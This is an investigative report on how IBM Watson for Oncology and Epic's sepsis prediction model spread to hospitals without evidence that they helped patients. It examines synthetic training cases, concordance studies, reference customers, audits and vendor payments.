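Memorial Sloan Kettering defended the synthetic cases. It said that the partners had started with real patient records in 2014, while the product was still in development, and that IBM had then judged synthetic cases more suitable. Synthetic cases can follow the newest treatment standards, which old records don't reflect, and can include several acceptable treatments instead of only the one a patient received. The hospital said the cases represented groups of its actual patients.

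This is a reasonable way to build software that passes on expert advice, especially in a field where guidelines change quickly. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford professor of medicine, told STAT that he would want some check that the synthetic cases were representative.

IBM's customers got a different impression of the training. Product information dated 15 February 2017 referred to "thousands of historical cases" and thousands of hours of work by Sloan Kettering's doctors and analysts. Nigam Shah, a Stanford specialist in medical data, told STAT that people believed they were getting the consensus of the whole hospital, when it was that of "a small subset". He called this "not honest", though he also thought it was the kind of marketing spin that companies increasingly get away with.

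### What IBM said in public, and when

Norden was promoting the product in the same month as the first deck. At the June 2017 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), he gave an overview of data that OncologyTube's *Clinical Utility of Watson for Oncology (WFO)* described as "demonstrating clinical utility". In IBM's blog post about the meeting, *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson*, he wrote that Watson agreed with expert physicians in the vast majority of cases. He acknowledged one limit of these studies when he told Business Insider that agreement was not "the ultimate endpoint we're interested in", but he did not publicly make the criticism of their design that he made to managers later that month.

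After leaving IBM, he became chief medical officer of Cota, a cancer data company that was already developing a joint product with Watson Health. His July deck had suggested that working with Cota could give Watson the real-world evidence it lacked. He told Black (2018), in *Cota CMO Details Collaboration with IBM Watson Health*, that the two companies' combined capabilities were "unsurpassed" and that he had moved because he liked start-up culture. When STAT asked about the decks, he declined to comment, saying he no longer worked for IBM.

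| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | DiSanzo says that doctors would "revolt" if she took the product away | STAT |
| 25 June 2017 | Mark Kris, the lead trainer, predicts that Watson will become part of every patient's care, but says he has no trial result yet | The ASCO Post |
| 26 June 2017 | Norden presents the first deck | STAT |
| 27 July 2017 | Norden presents the second deck | STAT |
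| Early August 2017 | Norden leaves IBM | Scientific American |
| 5 September 2017 | IBM's "Get the Facts" page answers STAT's first investigation | Becker's Hospital Review |
| September 2017 | Ginni Rometty, IBM's chief executive, says "you must be transparent" about training data | STAT |
| April 2018 | John Kelly, the senior vice president whose division includes Watson, says the product is "going fabulously" | STAT |
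| About May 2018 | Kelly says Watson "has ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results" | STAT |
| 25 July 2018 | STAT publishes; the same morning, an IBM executive tells staff about plans to add real patient data | Ross and Swetlitz |
| 6 and 11 August 2018 | DiSanzo and then Kelly publish replies | Becker's Hospital Review |

The dates weaken some of the apparent contradictions. DiSanzo gave her interview in the month of the first deck and may not have seen it yet, and Kris worked for the hospital. Kelly's claim in the spring of 2018 is much harder to excuse. It came about ten months after Norden told Watson Health's managers that the training cases were synthetic, and it was wrong about the product then on sale. Nothing published shows that Kelly, who ranked above the division, had read the decks. He may have repeated what subordinates told him, in which case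 people in the division knew better, and the correction didn't reach him or didn't change what he said.

### What IBM changed

IBM responded to STAT by citing its 11 software releases of the past year and the national guidelines in them. It also called the report "not an accurate or timely representation", according to Morris. The complaint about timing was fair, since the decks were a year old and the software had changed. But IBM identified no specific error in the statement Morris quotes.

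The releases are evidence that IBM kept working on the product, and adding national guidelines is close to what Norden had proposed. But the number of releases does not show whether IBM fixed a given error, because eleven releases could add new cancers and leave the old dangerous recommendations in place. STAT could not establish whether IBM had adopted any of Norden's suggestions.

A year after Norden's warning, IBM was moving in his direction but had not finished. At an internal meeting on 25 July 2018, Lisa Rometty, a Watson Health vice president (not the chief executive), said that the software would start to include local treatment advice and, for the first time, real patient data. Memorial Sloan Kettering's advice would remain the basis of the software. STAT obtained a recording of the meeting, and *IBM addresses Watson Health woes by adding regional treatment advice, STAT finds* in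 Becker's Hospital Review summarises it. A hospital official in Thailand said that a version with the National Comprehensive Cancer Network's guidelines was still in preparation.

*IBM Watson Oncology* (Nelson, 2018) lists the six examples of benefit that Kelly gave in his August reply, most of them about IBM's genomics and trial-matching tools. The only clinical results he gave for Watson for Oncology came from Manipal, where the published agreement rate for breast cancer was now 93% and doctors said the software was changing their tumour board's recommendations in 9% to 11% of cases. Changing about one case in ten would be a substantial effect, but Kelly offered no evidence that those patients did better, and the bevacizumab case shows that new advice can also be worse.

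### Five meanings of "overridden"

A company can disregard bad news about a product by not testing it, designing tests to make it look good, keeping results confidential, failing to act on results that reach senior managers, or pressing staff to stay silent. There is good evidence of some of these in the case of Watson for Oncology, and no evidence of others.

IBM had run no controlled trial by September 2017, so it had no trial result to override. The lack of a trial is more serious because, in the June deck, a senior specialist expected the product to fall short and gave the commercial danger as a reason not to test it then. The deck doesn't show that his advice was why IBM ran no trial. Budget requests and minutes would show whether anyone at IBM proposed a trial and who turned it down. The protocols of the outcome studies that executives described as under way in 2017 would show how serious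 those plans were.

The charge that IBM designed its tests to flatter depends on Norden's account. He was well placed to judge, as The ASCO Post lists him as a co-author of one of the concordance studies. STAT reports that the studies "were designed to generate favorable results", which goes further than the words it quotes from him. Norden's phrase describes the effect of the design, and a team could choose a weak design because it was quick and cheap. Early drafts of the protocols, and emails about the scoring rule and the second reviews, could show what the researchers intended.

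The best-supported claim is that IBM kept the findings confidential. It did not publicly acknowledge the problems in the year between the decks and STAT's story, and during that year Kelly described the training data in a way that the July deck contradicts. How much IBM told its customers privately remains unknown. Safety notices and release notes sent to hospitals would show this, especially any that mentioned bleeding and bevacizumab.

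Norden's findings went to his superiors, but the evidence on whether they had any effect is mixed. IBM kept selling the product, and no report describes a pause, a recall or a warning to buyers. The software did change, however, partly in ways he had recommended. Without IBM's internal error log, outsiders can't tell whether IBM acted on his findings or would have made the same updates anyway. The log would settle much of this if it listed each unsafe recommendation with the software version that produced it, the date of the fix and the reason for the change.

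No published evidence shows that IBM pressed anyone to stay silent. Employees who "confide" doubts may fear the consequences of speaking openly, or they may be talking to a colleague they trust. Norden left within days of his second deck, but he said he was drawn to a smaller company, and he continued to work with IBM. He has refused to discuss the decks, as one would expect of a former executive with an ordinary duty of confidentiality. His exit agreement, internal complaints from staff, or testimony under oath could change this assessment.

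## Why did hospitals buy Watson without evidence that it helped patients?

Hospitals considering Watson for Oncology never saw the slide decks in which IBM's specialist criticised it, and IBM had no clinical trial to show them. They could look at who else had signed up and at studies of how often the software agreed with doctors. Most of that evidence came from people with a stake in the product, and none of it showed that patients did better.

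### How one hospital's name wins the next

A reference customer is a buyer or partner whose name and experience the vendor uses to win other buyers. This works because it is easier to find out who uses cancer-treatment software than to check its advice. A manager at an ordinary hospital can't judge advice on colon cancer, but may reasonably assume that a leading cancer centre wouldn't lend its name to bad software. That assumption holds only if the leading centre tested the software. If it joined for other reasons, a hospital that follows its example has learned nothing about the software's quality, but becomes another name that the vendor can show to the next buyer.

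IBM sought such partners deliberately. Its Danish subsidiary, IBM Danmark, drafted a contract with Region Hovedstaden, the authority that runs Copenhagen's public hospitals. The draft, *Samarbejdsaftale om benyttelse af cognitive computing-baserede løsninger*, describes agreements with important public and private organisations as a core part of Watson Health's global strategy. The two also planned to publicise their work jointly.

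IBM's marketing featured existing customers heavily. IBM illustrated its post on why concordance studies matter with a photograph of doctors at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida. Its product page presented case studies from hospitals in India, Mexico and Thailand, which Tupasela and Di Nucci traced to conference presentations of "early experiences". When Elekta, a maker of radiotherapy equipment, began offering Watson for Oncology to its own customers, it relied on Memorial Sloan Kettering's name to promote the software. AuntMinnieEurope's *Elekta teams up with IBM Watson Health* describes the hospital as IBM's collaborator, which trained the software and curated the studies the software displays.

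The name could sway even critical journalists. The technology magazine CIO ended a scathing article on another hospital's Watson project by assuring readers, without offering evidence, that IBM's oncology tool was "doing just fine" at Memorial Sloan Kettering.

Partners got benefits that did not depend on patients living longer. Under the Danish draft, the two sides expected to spend up to 100 million kroner over five years, split equally, and either could contribute technology or expertise instead of cash. The region also hoped to attract more international agreements and investment.

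### Memorial Sloan Kettering's stake

Memorial Sloan Kettering had the most valuable name of IBM's partners, but it is unclear whether the hospital earned fees for training the software or royalties on its sales. IBM and the hospital appear never to have published the terms of their agreement.

*Beyond Jeopardy!*, an early ASCO conference abstract from the hospital, IBM and the insurer WellPoint, included disclosures of its authors' interests. One hospital employee among them reported owning IBM stock, and nobody listed royalties from IBM. But such forms mainly record what authors earn personally, so they reveal little about the hospital's income.

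An internal hospital procedure from 2020 defines an institutional conflict of interest as a licence that brings the hospital equity, royalties or milestone payments while its own researchers are still developing or evaluating the licensed work (MSK, 2020). If IBM paid royalties, the Watson partnership would have fitted that definition closely, because the hospital's doctors were still training the product. The licence agreement would show whether IBM paid them.

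The hospital had reasons to take part even without royalties. Andrew Seidman, who led training sessions, said in an investigation reprinted by Scientific American that "we want cancer care to be democratized". There is no reason to doubt his sincerity, but a doctor who believes this will also want the product to spread, so a buyer should not rely on that doctor for an independent opinion of it.

### MD Anderson's $62 million

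MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, another early partner, used Watson to build its own product, the Oncology Expert Advisor. This famous hospital spent heavily on the system and publicised it without ever using it to treat patients. IBM described the product as separate from Watson for Oncology, so the project is not evidence about the advice Watson for Oncology gave.

Publicity for Watson came early. MD Anderson's *The future of cancer treatment and research* (2013) told patients that its doctors and researchers would "soon" use the system, starting with leukaemia. In TMC (2014), a Texas Medical Center publication, an IBM representative credited the hospital's team with one of the company's first "Aha!" moments about how health care works.

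Auditors from the University of Texas System, which includes MD Anderson, examined the contracts in autumn 2016, and their report became public on 31 January 2017. By then the hospital had spent $62.1 million on the project, according to The Cancer Letter's *Audit*. Technology companies often pay for projects like this, but MD Anderson paid for all of it itself (Engadget, 2017).

CIO, which gives the fullest account of the audit, reports that almost $40 million went to IBM and more than $21 million to the consulting firm PwC, nearly all of it without approval from the university's board. The auditors reviewed six purchases, worth $51.4 million, that the hospital had made without competition. Two lacked the formal justification that the rules required. Someone without authority had signed a change to one contract. The project had also not gone through the required IT governance process.

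During those procedures, somebody outside a project asks whether the product works and what else is available. A project that skips them can run for years before anyone has to answer those questions.

The project also kept growing. The first contract with IBM, from June 2012, covered one group of blood cancers. The project expanded to include five types of leukaemia after eight months and lung cancer two years later, and the parties extended the contract 12 times. In 2016 the hospital replaced its record system, and nobody adapted the adviser to the new one. IBM ended its support for the pilot that September. By then no doctor was using the system in clinical care, and IBM had agreed with the university that the system "is not ready for human investigational or ...".

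PwC's contract included trying the system at other hospitals, but this never happened. According to *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* in Becker's Hospital Review, the project's leader, Lynda Chin, blamed a "lack of engagement or interest" among partner hospitals, which suggests that a famous name was not enough to persuade them in this case.

Chin, who had left MD Anderson in April 2015, rejected most of the criticism. In Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, she said that the adviser was a technical success and that signing the contract change had been "genuinely a mistake", which staff quickly corrected. The auditors had treated the adviser as an IT purchase, but she considered it a research project and said, "It's an experiment." She added that the hospital's senior IT managers had attended the weekly meetings and could have objected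 there.

Her argument is partly convincing. Research does change direction, and no patient received treatment on the system's advice. The IT managers' presence also makes it hard to believe that she hid the project from them, although attending a meeting doesn't mean they approved the purchase. But if the project was an experiment with an uncertain result, it is odd that the hospital had told patients that doctors would soon be using the system.

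The sharpest dispute was over payment. The auditors found that MD Anderson had paid invoices whether or not contractors had done the work originally agreed. Chin called this inaccurate and said the contractors had met their deliverables, though these were not exactly the ones in the contract written 18 months earlier. William McRaven, the university's chancellor, accepted that the goals had shifted, but wrote that the incomplete records made it "impossible to determine" whether contractors had met the revised ones.

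IBM correctly pointed out that the auditors had not assessed the technology. Its staff said in BioWorld that the adviser was almost 90% accurate and that they were working with the hospital to publish the results. That figure means little unless we know what counted as a correct answer, and IBM still agreed that the system was unfit for clinical use.

MD Anderson's president, Ronald DePinho, who was married to Chin, said the hospital had paused the project to prepare "a more mature commercialization plan". The hospital hoped to offer the system to other cancer teams, so it was now a prospective seller as well as a customer whose opinion might help other buyers.

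### What the buyers wanted

The hospitals that signed up for Watson for Oncology wanted different things from it, and only some of those things required its advice to be better than a doctor's.

Jupiter Medical Center was one of two US hospitals that had adopted the product. A nurse there spent about 90 minutes a week typing in cases. Sujal Shah, an oncologist, told the STAT reporters that the journal articles made him more confident in a treatment he had already chosen, but that the software had not helped him choose it. The product did give Jupiter something impressive to tell patients, and its doctors were assuring them of a "worldwide consultation". That can help a hospital compete for patients even if the software's advice doesn't change any treatments.

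At Gachon University Gil Medical Center in South Korea, patients sat in a "Watson center" with five doctors and the software on a large screen. Uhn Lee, who ran the programme, valued the way junior doctors could use the survival figures on the screen to challenge their seniors, who would find it humiliating to insist on another treatment. Patients also took home a packet with treatment options and articles. These could be benefits, but they depend on the software being right. If it recommended the wrong treatment, a senior doctor who knew better would find it harder to object.

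Manipal Hospitals in India had too many patients for its specialists. Its tumour board, a group of 20 doctors, typically studied a case for a week and discussed it for an hour. S. P. Somashekhar, who chaired cancer care there, said there were five cases the board couldn't discuss for each one it did. Software that gave nearly the same answer in seconds would be very useful for those five, even if it never improved on the board. This is probably the best argument any customer made for Watson, and agreement with doctors is relevant evidence for it.

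UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia needed the advice most. Its generalists followed the software almost without exception. Nan Chen, whose company owned most of the hospital, called this "the kind of thing that IBM is dreaming about". But a prospective buyer can learn almost nothing from their compliance, because doctors who lack the knowledge to disagree will follow both good and bad advice.

Dutch hospitals did not sign up for Watson. Martijn van Oijen, a Dutch epidemiologist, thought highly of Memorial Sloan Kettering's specialists but pointed out that they were not the only experts. In China, more than 70 institutions introduced the system, according to a 2018 study that Tupasela and Di Nucci cite.

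### What the agreement studies counted

Published agreement rates range from about 33% in Copenhagen to 96% in India, and much of that difference comes from how researchers counted agreement.

The best-known study, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018), compared the software's recommendations with those of Manipal's tumour board for 638 breast cancers and reported 93% agreement. Six of the 11 authors worked at Manipal, which was already a customer. Four others worked for IBM or had retired from it, including Andrew Norden, who had criticised such studies to IBM's managers in 2017.

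The 93% agreement rate was measured after the board had reconsidered the cases where it disagreed with the software. Coiera (2018), who writes on health informatics, pointed out in *Journal Review* that the rate in the first comparison was 73%, and that the board's choice then matched a treatment labelled "recommended" in only 46% of all cases. Coiera also noted that two oncology fellows had read each record and decided what to enter into the software. The researchers didn't check whether the two would have entered the same things. The study also left out four types of breast cancer that the software hadn't been trained on.

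An earlier presentation of the same 638 cases shows how these numbers can mislead. HMP Global Learning Network reports agreement of 90% overall, 80% in cancers that had not spread and 45% in those that had. These figures can't all come from the same comparison, because the overall rate must fall between the rates for the two groups. The two lower figures fit the first comparison, where the overall rate was 73%. The presenters seem to have combined the overall rate from after the second review with the breakdown from before it.

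In Copenhagen, three oncologists at Rigshospitalet, Denmark's leading hospital, tried the software on 30 cases. Region Hovedstaden and IBM Danmark's *Kunstig intelligens og innovation i sundhedsvæsenet* (2017) gives the results under both ways of counting, so they can be compared with those from the first comparison at Manipal. Two other studies of breast cancer also separate the labels. One, from China, appears in the review *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*. In the other, *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, three breast cancer experts chose treatments without seeing the software's advice.

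| Study | Cases | Matches "recommended" | Also counting "for consideration" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, several cancers (Region Hovedstaden and IBM Danmark) | 30 | 27% | 73% |
| Manipal, breast, before the second review (Coiera) | 638 | 46% | 73% |
| China, breast chemotherapy (*Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*) | Not given in the review's summary | 25% | 69% |
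| Three experts, breast (*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*) | 88, with 223 expert opinions | 78% | 88% |

On the measure IBM's studies used, Watson scored 73% both in Copenhagen, where the hospital rejected it, and at Manipal, which became its showcase. The Danish figure is imprecise because it comes from only 30 cases (the true rate could easily lie anywhere from 54% to 88%), but it gives no reason to think that the software did much worse in Denmark on that measure.

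The gap is even smaller when only lung cancers are compared. Business Insider reported that the famous 96% agreement rate came from 112 lung cancers at Manipal, where the rate for colon cancer was 81%. In Copenhagen, the software put the oncologists' choice under one of its two favourable labels in 10 of 11 lung cases, or 91%.

Agreement between Watson and doctors was highest where doctors needed the least help. Another Chinese breast cancer study in the same review found 80% agreement on treatment after surgery and 50% in advanced disease. For hormone treatment, the rates were 99.6% and 7%. Treatment after surgery tends to follow settled guidelines. A second opinion would be worth paying for in advanced cancer, where the doctor has to weigh earlier treatments and the patient's condition.

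The scores also depend on which doctors take part. One of the three breast cancer experts had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York five years earlier, and she chose the software's "recommended" treatment in 84% of her cases, compared with 75% for the other two. That difference could be chance, but we would also expect it if the studies were partly measuring how closely a doctor's habits matched Memorial Sloan Kettering's.

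In Korea, staff at Gil Medical Center studied the hospital's own use of Watson. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, which the head of the hospital's Watson programme, Lee, co-wrote, covered 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer. Tupasela and Di Nucci put agreement between Watson and clinicians in this and other Korean pilots at around 40%. Gil's staff also wrote *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019), which covered patients from late 2016 and early 2017. In Thailand, IBM employees co-wrote *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021).

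These ties don't make the results false, and customers did publish unflattering numbers. But a hospital's staff know its patients and can access its records, so most research on a product like this will come from hospitals that have already bought it. Those that turn it down rarely write a paper. The Danish test, for example, became known through a regional report and the press.

Pooling the studies did not solve this. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine of them, with 2,463 patients, and counted a match under either label. Tupasela and Di Nucci point out that researchers tested different versions of the software, often without saying which, and entered different amounts of information about each patient, with 17 facts in Denmark but 13 in one Korean study.

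### Why agreement could not show benefit

A treatment adviser can improve a patient's treatment only when it disagrees with the doctor. Tupasela and Di Nucci make the point with four invented scenarios:

| | The doctors' choice is best | The doctors' choice is poor |
|---|---|---|
| **Watson agrees** | The patient gets the best treatment, as before | The patient gets a poor treatment, and the doctors feel surer of it |
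| **Watson disagrees** | The patient is harmed if the doctors switch | The patient benefits if the doctors switch to a better treatment |

A concordance study counts the patients in the top row. It can't show which column each patient belongs in, because that requires knowing which treatment was best.

Watson cost $200 to $1,000 per patient, so a hospital where its advice changed one decision in ten paid $2,000 to $10,000 for each change, including changes for the worse. The hospital would also benefit from any time Watson saved its doctors, which it could measure by timing their work.

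Manipal later ran a more useful kind of study, which IBM described in an entry for COCIR, a medical technology trade association. For 1,000 cases, the board made its decision, then saw the software's advice and evidence, and recorded its reasons if it changed its mind. Doctors said they changed about one decision in ten. Unlike agreement studies, this method measures how much the software influenced decisions. The remaining step was to find out what happened to the patients whose treatment changed.

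Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied prognosis in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, using past records of stomach cancer patients in Qingdao, China. Comparing patients whose treatment matched the software's advice with those whose treatment didn't is seriously flawed, because doctors often depart from standard treatment when a patient is old or frail. At Manipal, agreement with the software fell as patients' age rose. Frail patients would tend to die sooner even if the software's advice made no difference. A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides whose doctors see the advice.

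At a large cancer conference in 2017, IBM presented studies showing up to 96% agreement between Watson and doctors. pharmaphorum's *Studies show IBM Watson reaches mostly same cancer decisions as doctors* pointed out that the studies did not suggest the technology could improve decisions. IBM, however, had been presenting the first Manipal results as helping "reinforce the value of Watson".

### Copenhagen tries it first

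Rigshospitalet tested Watson for Oncology before deciding whether to buy it. Region Hovedstaden planned from the start to check Watson's advice against the region's own guidelines. The test ran from August to early November 2016, using a method that IBM's staff proposed and managed. IBM had been selling the product for about two years, but the region's report describes the version tested as a late-stage prototype.

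The oncologists counted the disagreements and examined what they were about. One patient had nerve damage and a cancer that was growing despite 11 rounds of FOLFOX, a chemotherapy combination. The software suggested more FOLFOX. A likely cause, according to the report, is that the software had no training in complex treatment that lasts for years. Differences between American and Danish guidelines don't explain the suggestion.

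Other disagreements were less clear-cut. In one case the software recommended FOLFOX chemotherapy alone, while the Danish doctors would have added another drug, panitumumab. Afterwards, IBM's clinical staff and the oncologists attributed many of the differences to guidelines and to how each side weighed the research. One Danish doctor told Tupasela and Di Nucci that American experts treated as important some studies "we completely discard in Europe". The Danes may have been wrong about some of those studies, and the test could not show which treatment choices would have helped patients live longer.

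Leif Panduro Jensen, who ran the hospital's cancer centre, said in CPH Post's *Computer system could kill rather than cure, doctors warn* (2017) that the software had suggested drugs that would have killed a patient who received them again. The article also reports that at least a third of the suggestions were completely wrong. The written report, however, records disagreement in only 8 of 30 cases, slightly over a quarter, and does not describe any treatment in its examples as fatal.

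After these 30 cases, the centre dropped a planned larger test. It concluded that the product was not ready for Denmark, and probably not for the rest of Europe. The doctors saw some promise in it as a reference work, a second opinion and a teaching tool. Jensen suggested giving the software continuous access to the newest European methods and then testing it again, but said this did not seem to fit IBM's plans. IBM also wanted a Danish partner to share the cost of adapting the product, but the centre would take part only if it had no direct costs.

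The test took three specialists about three months. It was too small to measure an agreement rate precisely, but a recommendation to give even one patient more of a failing drug is enough to make a buyer question the system. Unlike other buyers, the hospital had oncologists who could recognise a bad recommendation, and it had not yet committed itself to the product. UB Songdo would have had to borrow specialists to run the same test.

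The Capital Region of Denmark continued its relationship with IBM after rejecting the product. In *New agreement on developing artificial intelligence in the healthcare sector*, it announced a framework agreement with the company and set aside 30 million kroner over five years for AI projects. The region wanted to be among the five most popular places in the world for developing health care technology, and Sophie Hæstorp Andersen, who chaired the regional council, said "we should not be afraid of technology".

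## How did Epic's sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals?

Copenhagen's doctors tested Watson for Oncology because the region had to decide whether to buy it. Hospitals that already kept their records in Epic's software didn't face that decision with Epic's sepsis model, because the company offered it at no charge. The model also ran inside a system their staff used every day.

### Why hospitals wanted an alarm

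Sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, affects about 1.7 million American adults each year, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* puts yearly deaths at more than 350,000. Early signs such as fever, a fast heartbeat and a low white blood cell count also occur in many other conditions. Karandeep Singh, who led the 2021 external validation of Epic's model, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that a sepsis diagnosis is certain only after the fact.

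Doctors try to treat sepsis quickly with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. For a patient with a 20% risk of dying, a one-hour delay would raise the risk to 20.8%, and a six-hour delay to about 25%.

The US government also grades hospitals on sepsis care. Its SEP-1 measure covers lactate tests, blood cultures, antibiotics, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, with deadlines at three and six hours (Quality Reporting Center, 2019). A hospital passes on a patient only if staff complete every required step. If they complete each of five steps 95% of the time, and misses are independent, the hospital passes on only 77% of patients. A manager could want earlier warnings just to raise this score, whether or not they saved lives. *Association Between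 Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* reports that 20.3% of patients with suspected sepsis died before SEP-1 and 20.4% after it.

Many hospitals already had a sepsis alarm based on SIRS, a short list of signs of inflammation such as temperature and heart rate, but it worked poorly. T. Scott Isbell, who directs clinical chemistry at Saint Louis University Hospital, told Aquino (2019) that "that thing fired all the time". Women in labour could trigger it. Emily Barey of Epic told Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*, that by the company's own analysis, Epic's model found about 10% more septic patients in time than SIRS did, while alerting staff to 27% fewer patients.

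### How the first version worked

Epic built ESM v1 on 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic's developers looked at about 350 items in the records and kept around 50, including age, vital signs, chronic illnesses, blood results, feeding tubes and drips, and medication orders. Isbell was surprised to find no lactate on the list, since doctors routinely measure it when they suspect sepsis.

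The model is a penalised logistic regression. Each item has a weight, and the software adds up the weights that apply to a patient. It then converts the total, *s*, into a risk between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). While the developers are fitting the weights, a penalty pushes each weight towards zero unless the data strongly support a larger value. This makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in its training records.

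Suppose a patient's total corresponds to a 5% risk of sepsis, and a new blood result adds 0.7 to that total. This doubles the odds and raises the risk to almost 10%. At Saint Louis, the result would have set off an alert at the next 15-minute update, because the hospital's thresholds were 6% in the emergency department and 8% on the wards.

Epic fixed the model's weights before distributing it, so every hospital got the same formula. Epic used billing codes to label which patients had sepsis, and it dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. This labeling later turned out to explain much of the gap between Epic's results and other people's.

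Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 but also gave customers less flattering figures. According to an Epic report that Isbell described, the model's positive predictive value was 16% at a threshold of 4% and 50% at a threshold of 40%. A hospital that chose the lower threshold could have known from these figures that about five in six alerts would be wrong.

### From Epic to the ward

At least one hospital group, UCHealth in Colorado, had a licence for ESM v1 in 2017, although the model is often dated to 2018. New customers could get it in Epic's standard starting package, the Foundation System. Existing customers could download it and have Epic's staff install it, according to an article Epic published to promote the model (Epic, 2019).

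A hospital that wanted a rival's model had to find a budget, negotiate a contract and connect the product to its records. Each step gave someone a reason to ask whether the model worked. With Epic's model, the hospital still had to choose a threshold and decide who would get the alerts, but nobody had to defend the spending. No US regulator had to approve the model first. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Singh and his colleagues blamed the model's spread on this mixture of easy integration and loose regulation.

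The rest of the model's spread came from Epic's size, though the company's market share is less clear than the coverage suggests. The University of Michigan's article says that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use Epic, but Mind Matters' *An Epic Failure* (2021) says that Epic holds the records of 56% of the *population*. TechTarget puts the company at 42% of the acute care market in 2024. The 56% figure is probably a share of patients that someone misreported as a share of hospitals.

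Researchers without a customer's login could not check Epic's claims about the model. Epic's staff wrote in *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) that the details of the model's development were available to "Epic organizations", and they sent readers with questions to the UserWeb, the company's site for customers. Epic called this "complete transparency" for customers, who could indeed see a good deal. For example, a clinician could hover over a score to see what had gone into it. Singh also objected in ContagionLive's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* that the developer alone decides what goes into a confidential information sheet. Researchers at customer hospitals could examine the model, but they could not publish proprietary details, and *Health record company pays hospitals* (2021) reports that they might also worry about damaging their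 employer's relationship with Epic.

Epic built a "validation utility" that let each health system measure the model's performance on its own patients, as experts recommend. IBM's customers had nothing comparable. But hospitals did not have to use the utility before going live, and Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them internally. Saint Louis had used the model for months when Isbell said his team was still collecting the data to see how it did "in real life". Staff there were responding to perhaps 50% to 60% of alerts within half an hour.

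### The Honor Roll

In 2017 Epic also began paying hospitals to adopt the features and practices it recommends, through its Honor Roll, or Good Maintenance Grant Program. STAT investigated the program in July 2021 and found that payments reached $1 million and that hospitals could earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year by starting to use Epic's predictive algorithms and making other technical upgrades, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*.

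Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and encouraged features that "help save lives", improve data exchange and make patients and doctors more satisfied. It confirmed that participants had to have a sepsis prediction model, because sepsis is the leading cause of death in hospitals. But a hospital could use another vendor's model or build its own.

By Epic's account, a hospital could earn the credit with any sepsis model, which is a fair reply to the charge that Epic paid hospitals to choose its own. In practice, a hospital that needed a model could pay for a rival's, spend months building one, or switch on the free one in its record system, and most would probably choose the free one. Epic's account also implies that hospitals could earn the credit without showing that patients did better with the model.

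Nobody outside Epic can say how much of any award depended on the sepsis model. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, pointed out that the company had not published its criteria or how it calculated payments. He told STAT that "Epic will crow about its [algorithm] adoption rates", and that there would be a problem if the company was in effect paying for those adoptions. His worry is reasonable, because the number of hospitals using the model is persuasive only if they chose it on its merits, and a grant gives them another reason to choose it.

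There is less evidence that the money kept hospitals from criticizing the model. In 2018, Michigan Medicine won $440,000 in credit towards its future Epic bills, according to the University of Michigan's *Michigan Medicine awarded $440,000 for health IT contributions* (2018). Three years later, its researchers published the study that most damaged the model's reputation.

The programme is still running. NYC Health + Hospitals (2025), the city's public hospital system, announced a $748,000 grant and said that 17% of eligible organisations had made the 2024 list. The grant is about $18 for each of its 42,000 employees, which would hardly sway the whole organisation but may matter a lot to the department that pays Epic's invoices. Smaller groups got less. Becker's Hospital Review's *64 health systems make Epic's 2025 Honor Roll* (2025) lists $261,000 for TidalHealth in Maryland and $185,000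 for SUNY Upstate in Syracuse. Its *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* (2026) reports $755,000 for FMOL Health in Louisiana and $418,000 for Temple Health in Philadelphia.

It is unclear whether predictive models still count toward a grant. The categories that hospitals and journalists list for 2025 and 2026 include ease of use, infrastructure, population health, "enterprise data and analytics" and "staying current". None is explicitly about prediction, but a sepsis model could fit under several. Even if one component still required a model, a hospital could now skip that component and still get a grant, because the lowest tier requires only five of the eight.

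### The hospitals that said it saved lives

When critics attacked the model in 2021, Epic cited its customers' results. A spokesperson told Becker's that sepsis mortality had fallen by 22% at Prisma Health in South Carolina and that Yale had cut sepsis deaths by 7%.

Reports of the Prisma figure differ. A month earlier, Epic had told the magazine Wired that a Prisma study of 11,500 patients showed a 4% reduction in mortality. Both numbers could be right if the 4% meant four percentage points off a death rate of about 18%, but neither report says so. The study was published two years later as *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and colleagues, 2023) and covered 11,512 hospital stays at one 746-bed hospital. It reported that the death rate fell from 24.3% to 15.9%, a drop of 35%, and that the adjusted odds of death fell by 44%. Both declines apply only to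 patients who had a score of at least 5 and had not yet received suitable antibiotics.

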